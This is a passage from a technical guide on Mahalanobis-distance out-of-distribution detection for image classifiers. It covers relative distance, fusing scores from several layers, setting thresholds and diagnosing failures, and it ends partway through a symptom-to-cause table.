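A large group of directions can help even if each one contributes little. Adding 503 weak directions to nine strong ones improves the ratio if the weak directions' average $S_i$ is at least 12% of the strong directions' average. Kamoi and Kobayashi's weak directions evidently met a threshold of this kind on house numbers. For Ren and colleagues' network, which has 640 features, the threshold for adding 520 directions to the best 120 is about 30%, but their measured separation was close to zero.

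Accurate variance estimates matter as much as separation. If held-out ID inputs have an average squared deviation of five times the estimated variance in some direction, that direction adds 50 to the variance of the scores instead of 2, as much as 25 well-estimated directions. Shrinkage reduces the influence of such a direction without removing it.

The rule also assumes that squared deviations in different directions are independent. If some images have unusually large deviations in every direction, their scores vary more than $\sqrt{2k}$ implies. This may partly explain why Janiak and colleagues found models with strong separation in many directions but no better FPR95.

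A builder can estimate $S_i$ with the same simulated shifts and held-out classes used in choosing the layer. If weak directions help detect noise and scanner changes but not the held-out classes, removing them would improve detection of the held-out classes but worsen detection of noise and scanner changes.

### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance reduces the influence of shared directions without a cut-off. It fits one extra Gaussian to all the training features together, with the global mean $\mu_0$ and the total covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian:

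$$s_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c D_c(z) - D_0(z), \qquad D_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The background distance $D_0$ is the same for every class, so subtracting it does not change which class is nearest. Apart from a constant and a factor of $-2$, the score is the log-likelihood ratio of the nearest class's Gaussian to the background Gaussian. A high score means the input fits the nearest class poorly compared with how well it fits the training data as a whole.

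To see what the subtraction removes, whiten the features by the within-class covariance and rotate them until the class means are uncorrelated. Let $x_i$ and $m_i$ be the coordinates of the input and the nearest class mean, measured from the global mean, and let $b_i$ be the variance of the class means in direction $i$. The within-class variance is now 1 and the total variance is $1 + b_i$, so

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \sum_i \left[(x_i - m_i)^2 - \frac{x_i^2}{1+b_i}\right] = \sum_i \left[\frac{b_i}{1+b_i}\,x_i^2 - 2m_i x_i + m_i^2\right]$$

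In a direction where the class means coincide, $b_i$ and $m_i$ are both zero. The within-class and total variances are then equal, so the direction contributes $x_i^2$ to both distances and cancels from the relative distance. In other directions, the quadratic term has weight $b_i/(1+b_i)$, the fraction of the total variance that lies between classes. The relative distance thus weights directions softly by class separation, whereas *ReMaD* makes a hard selection by variance.

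Take within-class variances of $(1, 1)$, between-class variances of $(9, 0)$, a global mean of zero and a nearest class mean of $(3, 0)$. For the input $(4, 5)$, the distances are

$$D_c = \frac{(4-3)^2}{1} + \frac{5^2}{1} = 26, \qquad D_0 = \frac{4^2}{10} + \frac{5^2}{1} = 26.6, \qquad s_{\text{rel}} = -0.6$$

The plain score clearly flags this input, since class members average 2. The relative score is $-0.6$, the same as for $(4, 0)$, so a deviation of 5, or even 50, has no effect on it.

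Now suppose the other class mean is at $(-3, 0)$ and a second input is at the origin, in the gap between the classes. Its plain and relative distances are both 9. The plain score ranks the first input as more unusual than the second, and the relative score reverses that order.

The number of classes limits how many directions remain after the subtraction. The means of $C$ classes differ in at most $C - 1$ directions, so a detector uses at most nine directions for ten classes and one for two. With 1,000 ImageNet classes and 768 features, every direction can remain. The other directions cancel exactly only if both covariances come from the same data, with either no ridge or the same one. Applying Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to each matrix separately leaves a small remainder.

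### Gains on near-OOD inputs

Ren and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated data with 1,024 features. Two classes differed only in the first feature, and the OOD inputs lay eight standard deviations outside the classes in that feature. This added 64 to their squared distance, but the other 1,023 features made the squared distances of ID inputs vary by about 45. The plain score had an AUROC of 83.1%. The relative score, which cancelled almost all of that noise, reached 100%.

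Their results on real data depended strongly on how much training the network had received for the task. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Network | Known classes | OOD inputs | Plain | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Wide-ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Convolutional network, trained from scratch | 10 classes of bacteria (DNA) | 60 other classes | 53.1 | 69.0 |
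| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| BERT, pretrained only | Chatbot requests | Unknown intents | 75.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Chatbot requests | Unknown intents | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 10 classes of bacteria (DNA) | 60 other classes | 55.9 | 72.0 |

The gains were large for pretrained networks without fine-tuning and mostly disappeared after fine-tuning, except on the DNA data. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish the classes, leaving little for the relative score to cancel.

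On the DNA data, the plain score also got worse as the classifier improved. With the convolutional network, the score's AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% later, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. This is a practical advantage, because someone without OOD data cannot tell when to stop training to get the best results from the plain score.

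In Janiak and colleagues' tests on 12 transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet, the relative score's FPR95 was lower than the plain score's on seven models and higher on five. Both averaged 37.2%, and they were also nearly equal on length-normalized features. The relative score helped most on models trained only on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' results on fine-tuning, and with the fact that 1,000 classes leave few directions to cancel.

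### What happens under covariate shift

The algebra suggests that the relative score should respond more to semantic novelty than to covariate shift. This inference assumes that noise, a new scanner or a different stain mostly moves features in directions that the classes share. A shift that also moves features along class-separating directions would still affect the score.

Gutbrod and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, reporting both scores separately for covariate shift, near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the plain score first and the relative score second.

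| Known data | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 58.6 / 49.5 | 63.2 / 52.2 | 90.9 / 60.7 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 56.0 / 38.2 | 76.5 / 67.7 | 51.5 / 35.5 |
| Brain MRI | 96.3 / 58.0 | 96.2 / 71.7 | 100.0 / 99.9 |

The relative score was worse in all nine comparisons, by an average of 21.8 points on covariate shift, 14.7 on near-OOD inputs and 15.4 on far-OOD inputs. The larger loss on covariate shift fits the inference, but the near-OOD losses go against a simple version of it. Most of the near-OOD tissue sets also differ in scanner or staining, so they do not test new classes alone.

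The number of classes probably explains much of the damage. The brain network distinguishes only healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease, so the relative score depends on a single direction. A different type of MRI scan or a new scanner can change the features greatly without moving them far along that direction. The tissue network has three classes, so its relative score depends on two directions.

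*WDiscOOD* provides a different test by scoring the two groups of directions separately. It measures the distance to the nearest class mean in the subspace that best separates the classes, and the distance to the global mean in the remaining subspace. The first distance worked better for detecting iNaturalist and two sets of scene photographs, while the second worked better for Textures, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. The Textures result fits the inference, but ImageNet-O consists of natural images from unknown classes, so semantic novelty can also appear in the remaining subspace.

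Adding the two parts gave a mean FPR95 of 49.9% on the ResNet-50, compared with 53.2% for the plain Mahalanobis score. On a vision transformer, the figures were 26.4% and 27.2%. The relative distance would have cancelled some of the information this combination used.

The relative score is therefore most promising when the task has many classes, the network is pretrained but not fine-tuned, and the unknown classes look like the known ones. The plain distance is the safer default when there are only a few classes, or when the main concern is a new scanner or a failing camera.

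A builder who expects both kinds of shift can set one threshold on $s_{\text{rel}}$ and another on $D_0$, which is already calculated as part of the relative score. In the worked example, $D_0$ is 26.6 for the input that the relative score misses, compared with an average of 2 for the training data. If each threshold accepts 97.5% of held-out ID inputs, the two together accept at least 95%.

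## Combining scores from several layers

A detector that uses four layers produces four squared distances for each input, and the builder has to combine them into one decision. The simplest way is to add them, but then the widest layers contribute most of the total.

### Why raw sums mislead

If a layer's features are Gaussian and the covariance is accurate, the squared distance of an ID input from its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with

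$$\mathbb{E}[D] = d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[D] = 2d$$

A layer's mean score does little harm in a sum because it adds the same amount to every input's total. The problem is the difference in spread, since scores from a layer with 64 features have a standard deviation of about 11, while scores from a layer with 2,048 features have a standard deviation of 64.

Suppose an input's squared distance in the 64-dimensional layer is four standard deviations, or about 45, above the mean. A detector using only that layer would clearly flag the input. If the two layers vary independently, a threshold on the summed score that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 108 above the mean of the sum. The input exceeds this threshold only if its squared distance in the larger layer is at least 63 above that layer's mean, which has a probability of about 16%.

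Dividing each distance by $d$ gives every layer a mean of 1, but it overcorrects. The standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.18 for the small layer and 0.03 for the large one, so the small layer's noise hides alarms in the large layer. Standardizing the distances, as in the chest X-ray study, treats both layers equally by subtracting each layer's mean ID distance $m_\ell$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$.

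The table shows how much the combined score rises, in its own standard deviations, when one layer's score rises by four standard deviations.

| Combination | Alarm in the 64-feature layer | Alarm in the 2,048-feature layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Each distance divided by $d$ | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Standardized, then averaged | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In theory $m_\ell = d$ and $\sigma_\ell = \sqrt{2d}$, but distances computed from real features fit the chi-squared distribution too poorly to rely on this. Distances are also smaller on the training data than on new ID inputs, so the builder should estimate both numbers on held-out ID data.

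### Average or maximum

Averaging the standardized scores works best when a shift affects many layers slightly. If the shift affects one layer strongly, taking the maximum score works best.

| Shift | Caught by the average | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard deviations in one layer | 64% | 96% |
| One standard deviation in all four layers | 64% | 37% |

The maximum needs a higher threshold because each extra layer can raise another false alarm. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations for a single layer, 2.23 for the maximum of four and 2.63 for the maximum of twelve. If all twelve layers used the single-layer threshold, 46% of ID inputs would set off at least one alarm.

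Scores from real layers are correlated because each layer computes its output from the one before. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the sum of four standardized scores has a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 2, so a high score from a single layer stands out even less. The maximum needs a lower threshold than it would for independent scores, because false alarms from different layers tend to occur on the same inputs. Setting the threshold from combined scores on held-out ID inputs accounts for the correlation for both the sum and the maximum.

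The maximum is also more sensitive than the average to errors in standardization. If $m_\ell$ is too low for one layer, that layer will supply the maximum too often, whereas the average only shifts by a constant. A layer whose ID scores have heavy tails is also a problem, because its occasional extreme scores raise the threshold for all the other layers. Replacing each score with its rank among held-out ID scores fixes this, but all scores above the highest held-out score then get the same rank.

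Bounded scores are another way to stop one layer from dominating. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each layer a score between 0 and 1 for whether an input lies closer to a typical known image or a typical unknown one, then average the scores. In their example, Gaussian noise made known and unknown images harder to separate in late layers, while defocus blur did so in early layers. Averaging across layers keeps some useful signal in both cases. The drawback of the bound is that one of $L$ layers can raise the average by at most $1/L$, however extreme the input is.

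### Weights learned from OOD examples

Lee and colleagues learned a weight for each layer. Their combined score is

$$M(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

where $M_\ell$ is the negative of the smallest squared distance at layer $\ell$. They chose the weights $\alpha_\ell$ with logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum that best predicts whether an image is ID or OOD. This also solves the problem of scale, because a layer with large distances can receive a small weight. A layer that does not help gets a weight near zero.

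On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the weighted sum rejected 91.5% of SVHN house numbers at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The penultimate layer alone rejected 54.5%. Another technique, input perturbation, rejected 92.3% without any extra layers. It changes each pixel slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class, then measures the distance again. Using both techniques raised the figure to 96.4%.

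Lee and colleagues tuned the weights and the perturbation size on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD set they used for testing. Part of the improvement from 54.5% to 91.5% may therefore come from tuning on examples of the inputs the detector is meant to catch.

To avoid this requirement, they also tried replacing the OOD examples with adversarial ones. They made these from ID images using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that a ResNet with both techniques rejected when it accepted 95% of ID images.

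| Training data | OOD images | Tuned on the same OOD set | Tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 94.1 |

The FGSM substitute worked well in some cases and badly in others, and a builder without OOD data cannot tell which case applies. FGSM adds a fine pixel pattern to an ordinary image, so the layers that reveal it may not be the ones that reveal a house number. The good result for LSUN on the CIFAR-10 network may partly reflect resizing noise in the commonly used LSUN files, which is also a fine pixel pattern. That noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the same substitute did much worse on LSUN with the CIFAR-100 network.

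The settings did not always transfer between attacks either. On a ResNet trained on SVHN, the detector reached an AUROC of 95.7% on DeepFool images when tuned on DeepFool and 72.2% when tuned on FGSM.

Krumpl and colleagues object to learned weights for this reason. When they fitted weights to a ResNet's four blocks using one OOD set at a time, the best weights differed between medical and natural images, and even between SSB-Hard and NINCO, the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet.

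### One model of the fused features

A weighted sum also ignores how the layers vary together. Adding the distances from two layers amounts to fitting one large Gaussian in which all the covariances between the layers are zero. If the builder joins the two feature vectors end to end and estimates the full covariance instead, the squared distance from a class mean splits into two parts:

$$D(z_1, z_2) = D_1(z_1) + (z_2 - \hat z_2)^\top \Sigma_{2|1}^{-1} (z_2 - \hat z_2)$$

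Here $\hat z_2$ is the best linear prediction of the second layer's features from the first layer's, and $\Sigma_{2|1}$ is the covariance of the prediction errors. The joint distance is therefore large when the second layer's features do not match this prediction, even if each layer's features are typical on their own.

The earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9 shows the effect if one feature comes from each layer. The joint distance of $(1, -1)$ is 20, while the separate distances add up to 2.

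In a joint model, wide layers can still hide an anomaly that shows up in a narrow one, because the variance of the squared distance is still twice the total number of features. Joining the four stages of a ResNet-50 gives 3,840 features and a standard deviation of 88, so an anomaly that adds 45 to the squared distance is still easy to miss.

PRISM, the method that Krumpl and colleagues propose, reduces this noise with PCA. It averages each layer's feature maps, normalizes each resulting vector to length one, joins the vectors, and keeps the 512 strongest directions. It then multiplies two scores:

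$$s(z) = \left[\min_c\,(u - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_u^{-1} (u - \mu_c)\right] \cdot \|r\|^2$$

The first factor is the tied Mahalanobis distance of the reduced vector $u$, with class means $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_u$ computed after the reduction. The second is the squared length of the residual $r$, the part of the joined vector that PCA discarded. Multiplying the two factors avoids choosing a relative weight, since rescaling either one changes every input's score by the same proportion. PRISM estimates everything from ID data.

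The next table compares variants by mean AUROC and FPR95, in percent, over natural, medical and industrial images.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, normalized | 88.4 | 39.4 |
| Separate normalized layers, uniform average | 90.1 | 32.1 |
| Joined layers, Mahalanobis distance without PCA | 92.8 | 24.8 |
| PRISM | 93.5 | 23.7 |
| PRISM without length normalization | 87.9 | 36.8 |

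Most of the improvement came from using several layers and modelling them jointly, while PCA and the residual added less than one point of AUROC. If the uniform average used unstandardized distances, some of its disadvantage may come from differences in scale between layers.

Length normalization mattered more than in many single-layer detectors, because without it PCA would use most of its 512 directions for whichever layer had the largest activations. Normalization also makes a small ridge matter more, as it does with a single layer. PRISM's ridge of 0.001 is at least 13% of the average variance in the 512 directions.

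The overall mean hides large differences between types of data. The next table gives AUROC in percent on the medical and ImageNet benchmarks.

| Method | Uses OOD data | Medical | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, normalized | No | 84.1 | 89.9 |
| Lee and colleagues' weighted sum | Yes | 98.4 | 54.4 |
| PRISM | No | 94.9 | 90.0 |

Learned weights gave the best medical result of the 23 methods compared, so they can be worthwhile when a clinic has representative examples of the expected shift. On ImageNet, the same procedure performed close to chance. PRISM did much better than chance there, but its AUROC was almost the same as that of a single normalized layer. These averages also include very easy OOD sets, such as handwritten digits for an ImageNet classifier.

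### Selecting layers before fusing them

*MM++* also joins normalized features and fits one tied covariance, but it uses fewer layers. It always keeps the penultimate layer and adds the layers at which the features become compressed most sharply. To measure compression, it takes the eigenvalues of each layer's within-class covariance, divides them by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and computes the entropy per feature:

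$$h_\ell = -\frac{1}{d_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{d_\ell} p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is higher when the variance is spread more evenly across many directions. The method ranks layers by the drop $h_{\ell-1} - h_\ell$ and ignores any layer where the value rises. The main experiments combine the penultimate layer with one other layer.

Dividing by $d_\ell$ is questionable for networks whose layers widen with depth. If the variance of 768 features is spread equally over all directions and then becomes concentrated equally in 100, $h$ drops by 0.0027. It drops by more, 0.0068, from a layer with 384 equal variances to one with 768, although nothing has been compressed. The rule may therefore select a layer in a Swin or ConvNeXt network because it is wider. Vision transformers with a constant width do not have this problem.

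The experiments used ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, as the known data. The table compares the AUROC (in percent) of the normalized penultimate layer and *MM++*. ImageNet-C contains corrupted images of known classes, so it tests covariate shift, while NINCO tests new classes.

| Network | ImageNet-C, one layer | ImageNet-C, fused | NINCO, one layer | NINCO, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
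| ViT-B/16 | 74.9 | 84.4 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| EVA02-S14 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.3 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Swin-T | 79.6 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 85.6 |

Fusion clearly helped with corrupted images but did little for new classes, and on EVA02-S14 it made them harder to detect. *MM++* describes its largest gains as near-OOD improvements, but all four datasets in that group show ImageNet classes under changed conditions, so someone looking for a detector of new classes could easily misread the label.

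Fusion improved the average AUROC over those four sets for 22 of 33 networks, but made almost no difference for the eight DeiT3 transformers. *MM++* attributes this to strong data augmentation, which makes the transformers' intermediate features similar to their final ones and so leaves less to gain from a second layer.

In an ablation on ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-C, the benefit of joining two layers depended on the covariance estimate. With a pseudo-inverse, two layers gave an AUROC of 76.1%, barely better than one layer. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage raised it to 84.4%. Using the pseudo-inverse without the penultimate layer gave 73.5%, worse than the penultimate layer alone.

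Shrinkage may have a large effect because transformer layers add small updates to the features from the layer before, which makes much of one layer predictable from another. The prediction errors then have tiny variances, and without shrinkage they can dominate the joint distance. A shortage of images is an unlikely cause. ImageNet-LT has about 116,000 training images, or 75 for each of the 1,536 joined features, and the inflation formula predicts that distances will be only about 1% too large. For the penultimate layer alone, shrinkage changed AUROC by at most 0.03 points in tests with the full ImageNet training set and with 115,000 images.

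Detection AUROC on ViT-B/16 rose with the second layer, fell with the third, and then rose again as more were added. The choice of two layers rests partly on such OOD results, so two may not be best for other data.

### Reducing each layer to one number

Joint models need a large covariance matrix. It takes less computation to reduce each layer to one number and model how those numbers vary together. Guglielmo and Masana (2025) did this in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* with energy scores, which summarize a layer's activations $a_i$ as $-\log\sum_i \exp(a_i)$. They collected the energies from every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested three ways of scoring the resulting vector. The table gives mean AUROC in percent.

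| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits only | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Best single hidden layer, chosen using OOD labels | 90.3 | 96.0 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 85.1 | 89.0 |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 81.8 | 86.2 |

Every combination did worse on average than the logits alone, even though for each OOD set some hidden layer did better than the logits. That layer is hard to identify in advance, and the oracle in the second row was also given whether high or low energy marked an OOD input. Energy discards the directions that a Gaussian score uses, so the result does not rule out combining Mahalanobis distances. It does show that combining all the layers can lose useful information from individual layers.

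*TrustMix* takes the simplest approach with Gaussian scores, fitting one Gaussian per block without class labels and averaging the raw squared distances. This is reasonable on a vision transformer because all the blocks have the same width. But the four stages of a ResNet-152 widen from 256 to 2,048 channels, so with average pooling and independent Gaussian features, the last stage would contribute 53% of the variance of the sum and the first only 7%.

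The method uses the average distance to decide how far to move a prediction towards a cautious fallback. Learning this relationship from ID validation data corrects the overall scale of the distance but cannot change how much each block contributes to it. On severely corrupted ImageNet images, a ResNet-152 had a calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 6.9% with the average distance and 10.3% with the energy of the logits. For a vision transformer, the two signals worked about equally well. The signals differ in both the layers they use and the type of score, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra blocks contributed.

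### One alarm or several

A combined score makes sense when every alarm leads to the same response, such as sending the image to a human. It is also the better choice when the expected shifts affect several layers weakly, because the separate scores might all stay below their thresholds. Without OOD examples, the builder can start with an average of standardized distances and move to a joint model with shrinkage if the joint model does better on simulated shifts.

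Separate alarms are more useful when the response depends on the cause. A failing camera needs maintenance, while an unfamiliar object may need a new class and new training data. If the system should still classify blurred images of known classes, a combined score that rises with blur will cause unnecessary rejections. The EVA02-S14 results also show that adding a layer to catch corruption can weaken the detection of new classes. Keeping the penultimate score as its own alarm preserves its ranking of inputs, though its threshold must be set to flag somewhat fewer inputs so that the other alarms don't raise the total false-alarm rate.

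The terms of the joint distance formula can serve as separate alarms while still using the correlations between layers. If $z_1$ holds the late features and $z_2$ the early ones, the first term measures how unusual the late features are, and the second measures how unusual the early features are given the late ones. The two terms are independent under the Gaussian model, and giving each its own threshold prevents either from masking the other.

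The layer that raises an alarm suggests its cause but doesn't prove it. Noise tends to show up in early layers and new classes in late ones, but the pacemakers in the chest X-ray study, a covariate shift, showed up in late layers. Before attaching a label such as "camera fault" to an alarm, the builder should run simulated faults and held-out classes through the detector and record which thresholds each one crosses. Storing every layer's standardized score with each alarm also lets someone check the label later against the actual cause.

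## Checking the fitted score and recognizing failure

A fitted score can run without errors and still rank inputs badly or raise far too many alarms. Four checks catch most of these faults: comparing scores on training and held-out inputs, setting the threshold, counting false alarms in each class, and testing covariate shift and new classes separately. Only the last check needs more than in-distribution (ID) data.

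### Scores on training and held-out inputs

Training scores alone are a poor check of the fit, because without shrinkage their average squared distance is exactly $d$ however bad the fit is. The builder therefore needs labelled ID inputs not used to train the network or fit the Gaussian, and measures each one's distance to the mean of its true class. The inflation formula gives the gap that estimation error should produce between these distances and the training distances.

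If the gap is larger than that, comparing three averages helps to find the cause. The builder fits the Gaussian to 80% of the network's training images, then averages the squared distance separately over those images, the other 20%, and new images.

- If the fitted images score much lower than the other training images, the covariance estimate is too noisy. The choices to revisit are the amount of shrinkage, the number of features and the use of per-class matrices.
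- If the other training images score much lower than new images, the network itself has pulled its training images towards their class means. The builder can fit the covariance to images that the network did not train on, provided there are several for each feature.

Only an uneven gap harms the ranking of inputs. To look for one, the builder can compute this ratio for each eigenvector of the fitted covariance:

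$$r_i = \frac{\text{average of } y_i^2 \text{ on held-out ID inputs}}{\lambda_i}$$

If $r_i$ is similar in every direction, a threshold set on held-out data is enough. If it is 1.1 in the strong directions and 5 in the weak ones, the builder should increase the shrinkage or drop some of the weak directions.

### Setting the threshold

With $m$ held-out ID scores and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the builder sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

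$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. A new ID input then exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha$, on average over possible held-out samples. This requires no Gaussian assumption, only that new ID inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

The true false-alarm rate of any single threshold still varies around the target $\alpha$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/m}$ for $m$ held-out inputs. For a 5% target, that is 2.2 percentage points with 100 inputs, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 5,000. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 inputs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the highest score.

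The usual target of a 5% false-alarm rate may be far too high in practice. At that rate, a detector checking 30 images a second from a camera would raise 90 false alarms a minute. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 80% of the OOD inputs, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

A builder who used some held-out inputs to choose the layer or the shrinkage should check the false-alarm rate on a separate set. A rate well above the target there suggests that the choices overfit the first set or that the two sets come from different sources.

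### False alarms by class

The overall false-alarm rate can be correct while a few classes produce most of the alarms. With 50 held-out images per class and a 5% rate, a typical class has two or three false alarms. Among 100 classes, the chance that at least one class reaches nine by luck is only about 7%, so a class with nine or more is worth inspecting.

The training data often show why a class behaves this way. The average squared distance over all classes is $d$, the number of features, but individual classes can differ. With 512 features, a class that averages 900 spreads more than the tied covariance allows, so its ordinary members trigger false alarms. A class that averages 200 spreads less, so OOD inputs near it can go undetected. If the classes with high averages also have long feature vectors, the builder should revisit length normalization. If their lengths are similar, class-specific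 matrices may help where there are enough images, and class-specific thresholds are a simpler alternative.

If a class has an ordinary average score on its training images but many of its held-out images trigger alarms, this suggests that the two sets of images differ, perhaps because of wrong labels or a different photographer.

The builder should also count how many false alarms fall on images that the classifier gets wrong, since those alarms may be useful. If the main purpose is to catch wrong predictions, softmax confidence is a hard baseline to beat. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested how well several scores separate correctly classified images from both misclassified images and images of new classes. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 86.9% and the Mahalanobis score had 65.9%.

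### Separate tests for covariate shift and new classes

A single OOD test set usually mixes both kinds of shift, so a good result may have little to do with detecting new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a test set, also called ImageNet-OOD, to isolate the effect of new classes. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes outside the 1,000 that ImageNet classifiers learn. The images come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, so the same process produced the images of known and new classes. They removed classes whose images could also show a known class, such as "viola", which looks like "violin".

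Three recent detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) reacted more strongly to ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, than to the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. This held when the two sets were matched by distance to the nearest ImageNet image, using 100 distance groups and features from a separate network trained without labels. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident, but changed the photograph's ViM ranking. ViM ranked it as more ordinary than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom and 61.6% afterwards.

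The matched-distance analysis has no separate result for the Mahalanobis score, but the wider tests included it. Its AUROC for telling new classes from ordinary ImageNet images was 64.8%, compared with 79.8% for softmax confidence. When the known classes appeared as sketches, its AUROC fell to 30.7%, so the score usually ranked a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one.

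*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP features to divide ImageNet-21K into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift. For the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50, AUROC rose by 3.5 points per semantic level and changed by 2.0 points per covariate level, mostly downwards. Semantic shift had more influence than covariate shift on most of the detectors tested.

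The two findings are compatible because mild covariate shift can hide a new class, while strong covariate shift can cause a detector to flag an image by itself. The levels of semantic and covariate shift in Long and colleagues' benchmark have no common unit, so the slopes do not show which shift has more effect at equal visual distance. ImageNet-21K also contains few drastic changes of style. When the researchers generated images in styles such as papercut, many detectors began to flag images because of their style.

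A builder needs three comparisons to tell these effects apart:

| Treated as known | Treated as unusual | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images of known classes | Altered images of known classes | Sensitivity to covariate shift |
| Ordinary images of known classes | Ordinary images of new classes | Sensitivity to new classes |
| Altered images of known classes | Equally altered images of new classes | Whether detection of new classes survives the shift |

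Published results often omit the last comparison, where Gaussian scores can fail badly. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, by Lee and colleagues, applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both known and unknown images. The table gives mean AUROC in percent.

| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 80.6 | 26.3 | 70.0 | 59.2 |
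| Mahalanobis on normalized features | 90.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 63.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 50.7 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Mahalanobis on several layers | 86.9 | 36.4 | 86.4 | 61.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 86.9 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 61.6 |

The likely cause is that the means and covariance describe clean images, while every test image now lies far from them. The builder can add mildly corrupted images to the data used to fit the Gaussian, or use a separate corruption detector and treat the new-class score as unreliable when it detects corruption. Lee and colleagues' detector updates its estimates of typical known and unknown features as new inputs arrive, and it reached 89.1% on corrupted ImageNet. It relies on recent inputs containing recognizable groups of known and unknown images. With all five unknown datasets mixed together, its AUROC on clean images fell to 68.1%.

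An untrained network is a useful control for any of these tests. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran seven detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights. The detectors still scored blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as ordinary, but their performance on ImageNet-OOD was near chance. If an untrained network separates a test set almost as well as the trained one, simple image statistics probably explain the result.

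### A test class that is still in the fitted data

Holding out a known class is a convenient way to simulate a new one, but it is easy to do incorrectly. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, with "memo" as the OOD class in a set of scanned documents. However, memos were in both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector. Scoring them as familiar was therefore correct, but the test counted it as an error.

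After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis version of the 77-number detector rose to 0.911. The ordinary Mahalanobis score on the network's features had an AUROC of 0.555 with the leak and 0.937 without it, so a leak does not always push AUROC below chance.

Balachandran proposes testing for this mistake by training a linear classifier on labeled examples to separate the supposed OOD class from the rest. A leak is likely if this classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the best label-free detector stays below 0.65. In a controlled trial, this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean settings. It also flagged one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, which is hard to separate but has no leak.

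Refitting the Gaussian without the suspect class gives a clearer answer. In the trial's 20 matched pairs, the best label-free AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class in the fitted data and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. Refitting takes minutes because the network stays the same. It can confirm a leak, but it does not replace retraining, because a network trained on a class has learned features for recognizing it.

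### From symptom to cause

An AUROC below 50% has several possible causes, and the pattern across test sets helps tell them apart. The table also covers other failures that appear in these tests.

| What the builder sees | Likely cause | Choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC far below 50% on every test set, including noise | Reversed sign | The direction of the threshold |
| Below 50% only on plain or blurred images | The images sit near the centre of an early layer's features | The layer |
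| Near or below 50% only on a held-out class | The class is in the fitted data | The data split |
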